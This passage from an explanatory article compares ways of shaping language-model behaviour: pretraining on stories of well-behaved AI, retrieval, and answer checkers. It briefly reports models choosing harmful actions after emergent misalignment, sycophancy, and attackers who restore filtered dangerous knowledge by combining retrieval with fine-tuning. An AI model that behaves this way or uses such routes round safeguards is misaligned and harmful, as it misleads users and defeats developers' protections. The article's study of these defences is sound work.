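| Accuracy after post-training (%) | No added text | Added throughout | Added in the last 10% | Added in the last 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
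| GSM8K (math) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| Average of all seven | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues consider this loss of capability minimal. They trained only one model per condition, so some of the differences may be chance, and adding text throughout training also changed the order of the data. An 11-point drop on two tests still seems too large to ignore. Adding the text late avoided most of the drop in school science but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points.

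The larger dispute is whether the effect would last in a commercial model. Before these results appeared, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that pretraining is a "minority influence" on alignment and that post-training matters much more. In the discussion of its post, the group added that a model learns to act as an agent late in post-training, and that this should mostly override any goals it acquired earlier. One reader objected that a model in a situation unlike anything in post-training may fall back on characters it learned from text.

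Tice and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't quickly erase the influence of pretraining text, but their models had no reinforcement learning, which the group considers the most important part of post-training and which developers now use heavily. The added text also didn't protect against emergent misalignment. After post-training, the model trained on stories about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model, so the effects of pretraining text are hard to predict even within this experiment.

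The test also measures something close to what the added text teaches. A base model trained on thousands of stories about AI systems making good choices should predict that the next fictional assistant will do the same. That prediction fits the new text better, but the single-question scenarios can't show whether the model would behave well over a long task with real tools.

### Looking up sources

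A developer can also use retrieval, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. If a chemist's birthday wasn't in the training data, the model can copy it from a retrieved biography instead of guessing. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the model can't lose anything it learned in training.

Retrieval works best for failures caused by limited data. It requires a source that contains the answer, a search that finds it, and a model that uses it. A model may need further training to use the answer well. In the experiments that rewarded declining to answer, documents helped the Llama model only a little before it was trained to give correct answers, and much more afterward.

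Training against sycophancy can interfere with a model's use of sources by making it less likely to accept their claims. But a model that accepts everything it retrieves as true will repeat a myth if the search returns a page that presents it as fact.

Retrieval can restore both the useful and the dangerous knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, but no defense they tried withstood an attacker who combined retrieval with fine-tuning. A company can restrict what the search returns if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights.

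### Checking answers before users see them

A separate checker can read the finished answer and block it, send it back for revision or add a warning. Like the filters that block copied passages, it doesn't change the model's abilities, but it can make the whole system less useful.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are bad, and a checker catches 90% of the bad answers but wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. It blocks 90 bad answers and 198 good ones, so more than two-thirds of the blocked answers are good, and 10 bad answers still get through. A stricter checker would catch more of those 10 but block more good answers. Korbak and colleagues cite research from 2020 to 2022 in which even the best safety filters missed a lot of undesirable text, which is one reason they use a classifier's judgments in training instead.

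Three of these methods still need a good classifier. Conditional training needs one to label the text, filtering needs one to choose what to remove, and the improved form of inoculation needs one to find clean examples. Standard inoculation needs only a description of the unwanted behavior, but the developer has to notice the behavior first. Adding text about well-behaved AI doesn't require sorting the existing data, but someone still has to decide which choices the new text should present as good.

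Some failures are easier to detect than others. A program can find copied passages by searching the training data, and a classifier can recognize most insults from the words alone. An invented birthday looks just like a real one, so a checker needs evidence about the world to recognize false statements, such as a database or a reliable document.

Sycophancy is even harder to address, because agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Repeating the question without the user's opinion can show that the opinion changed the answer, but not which answer is right.
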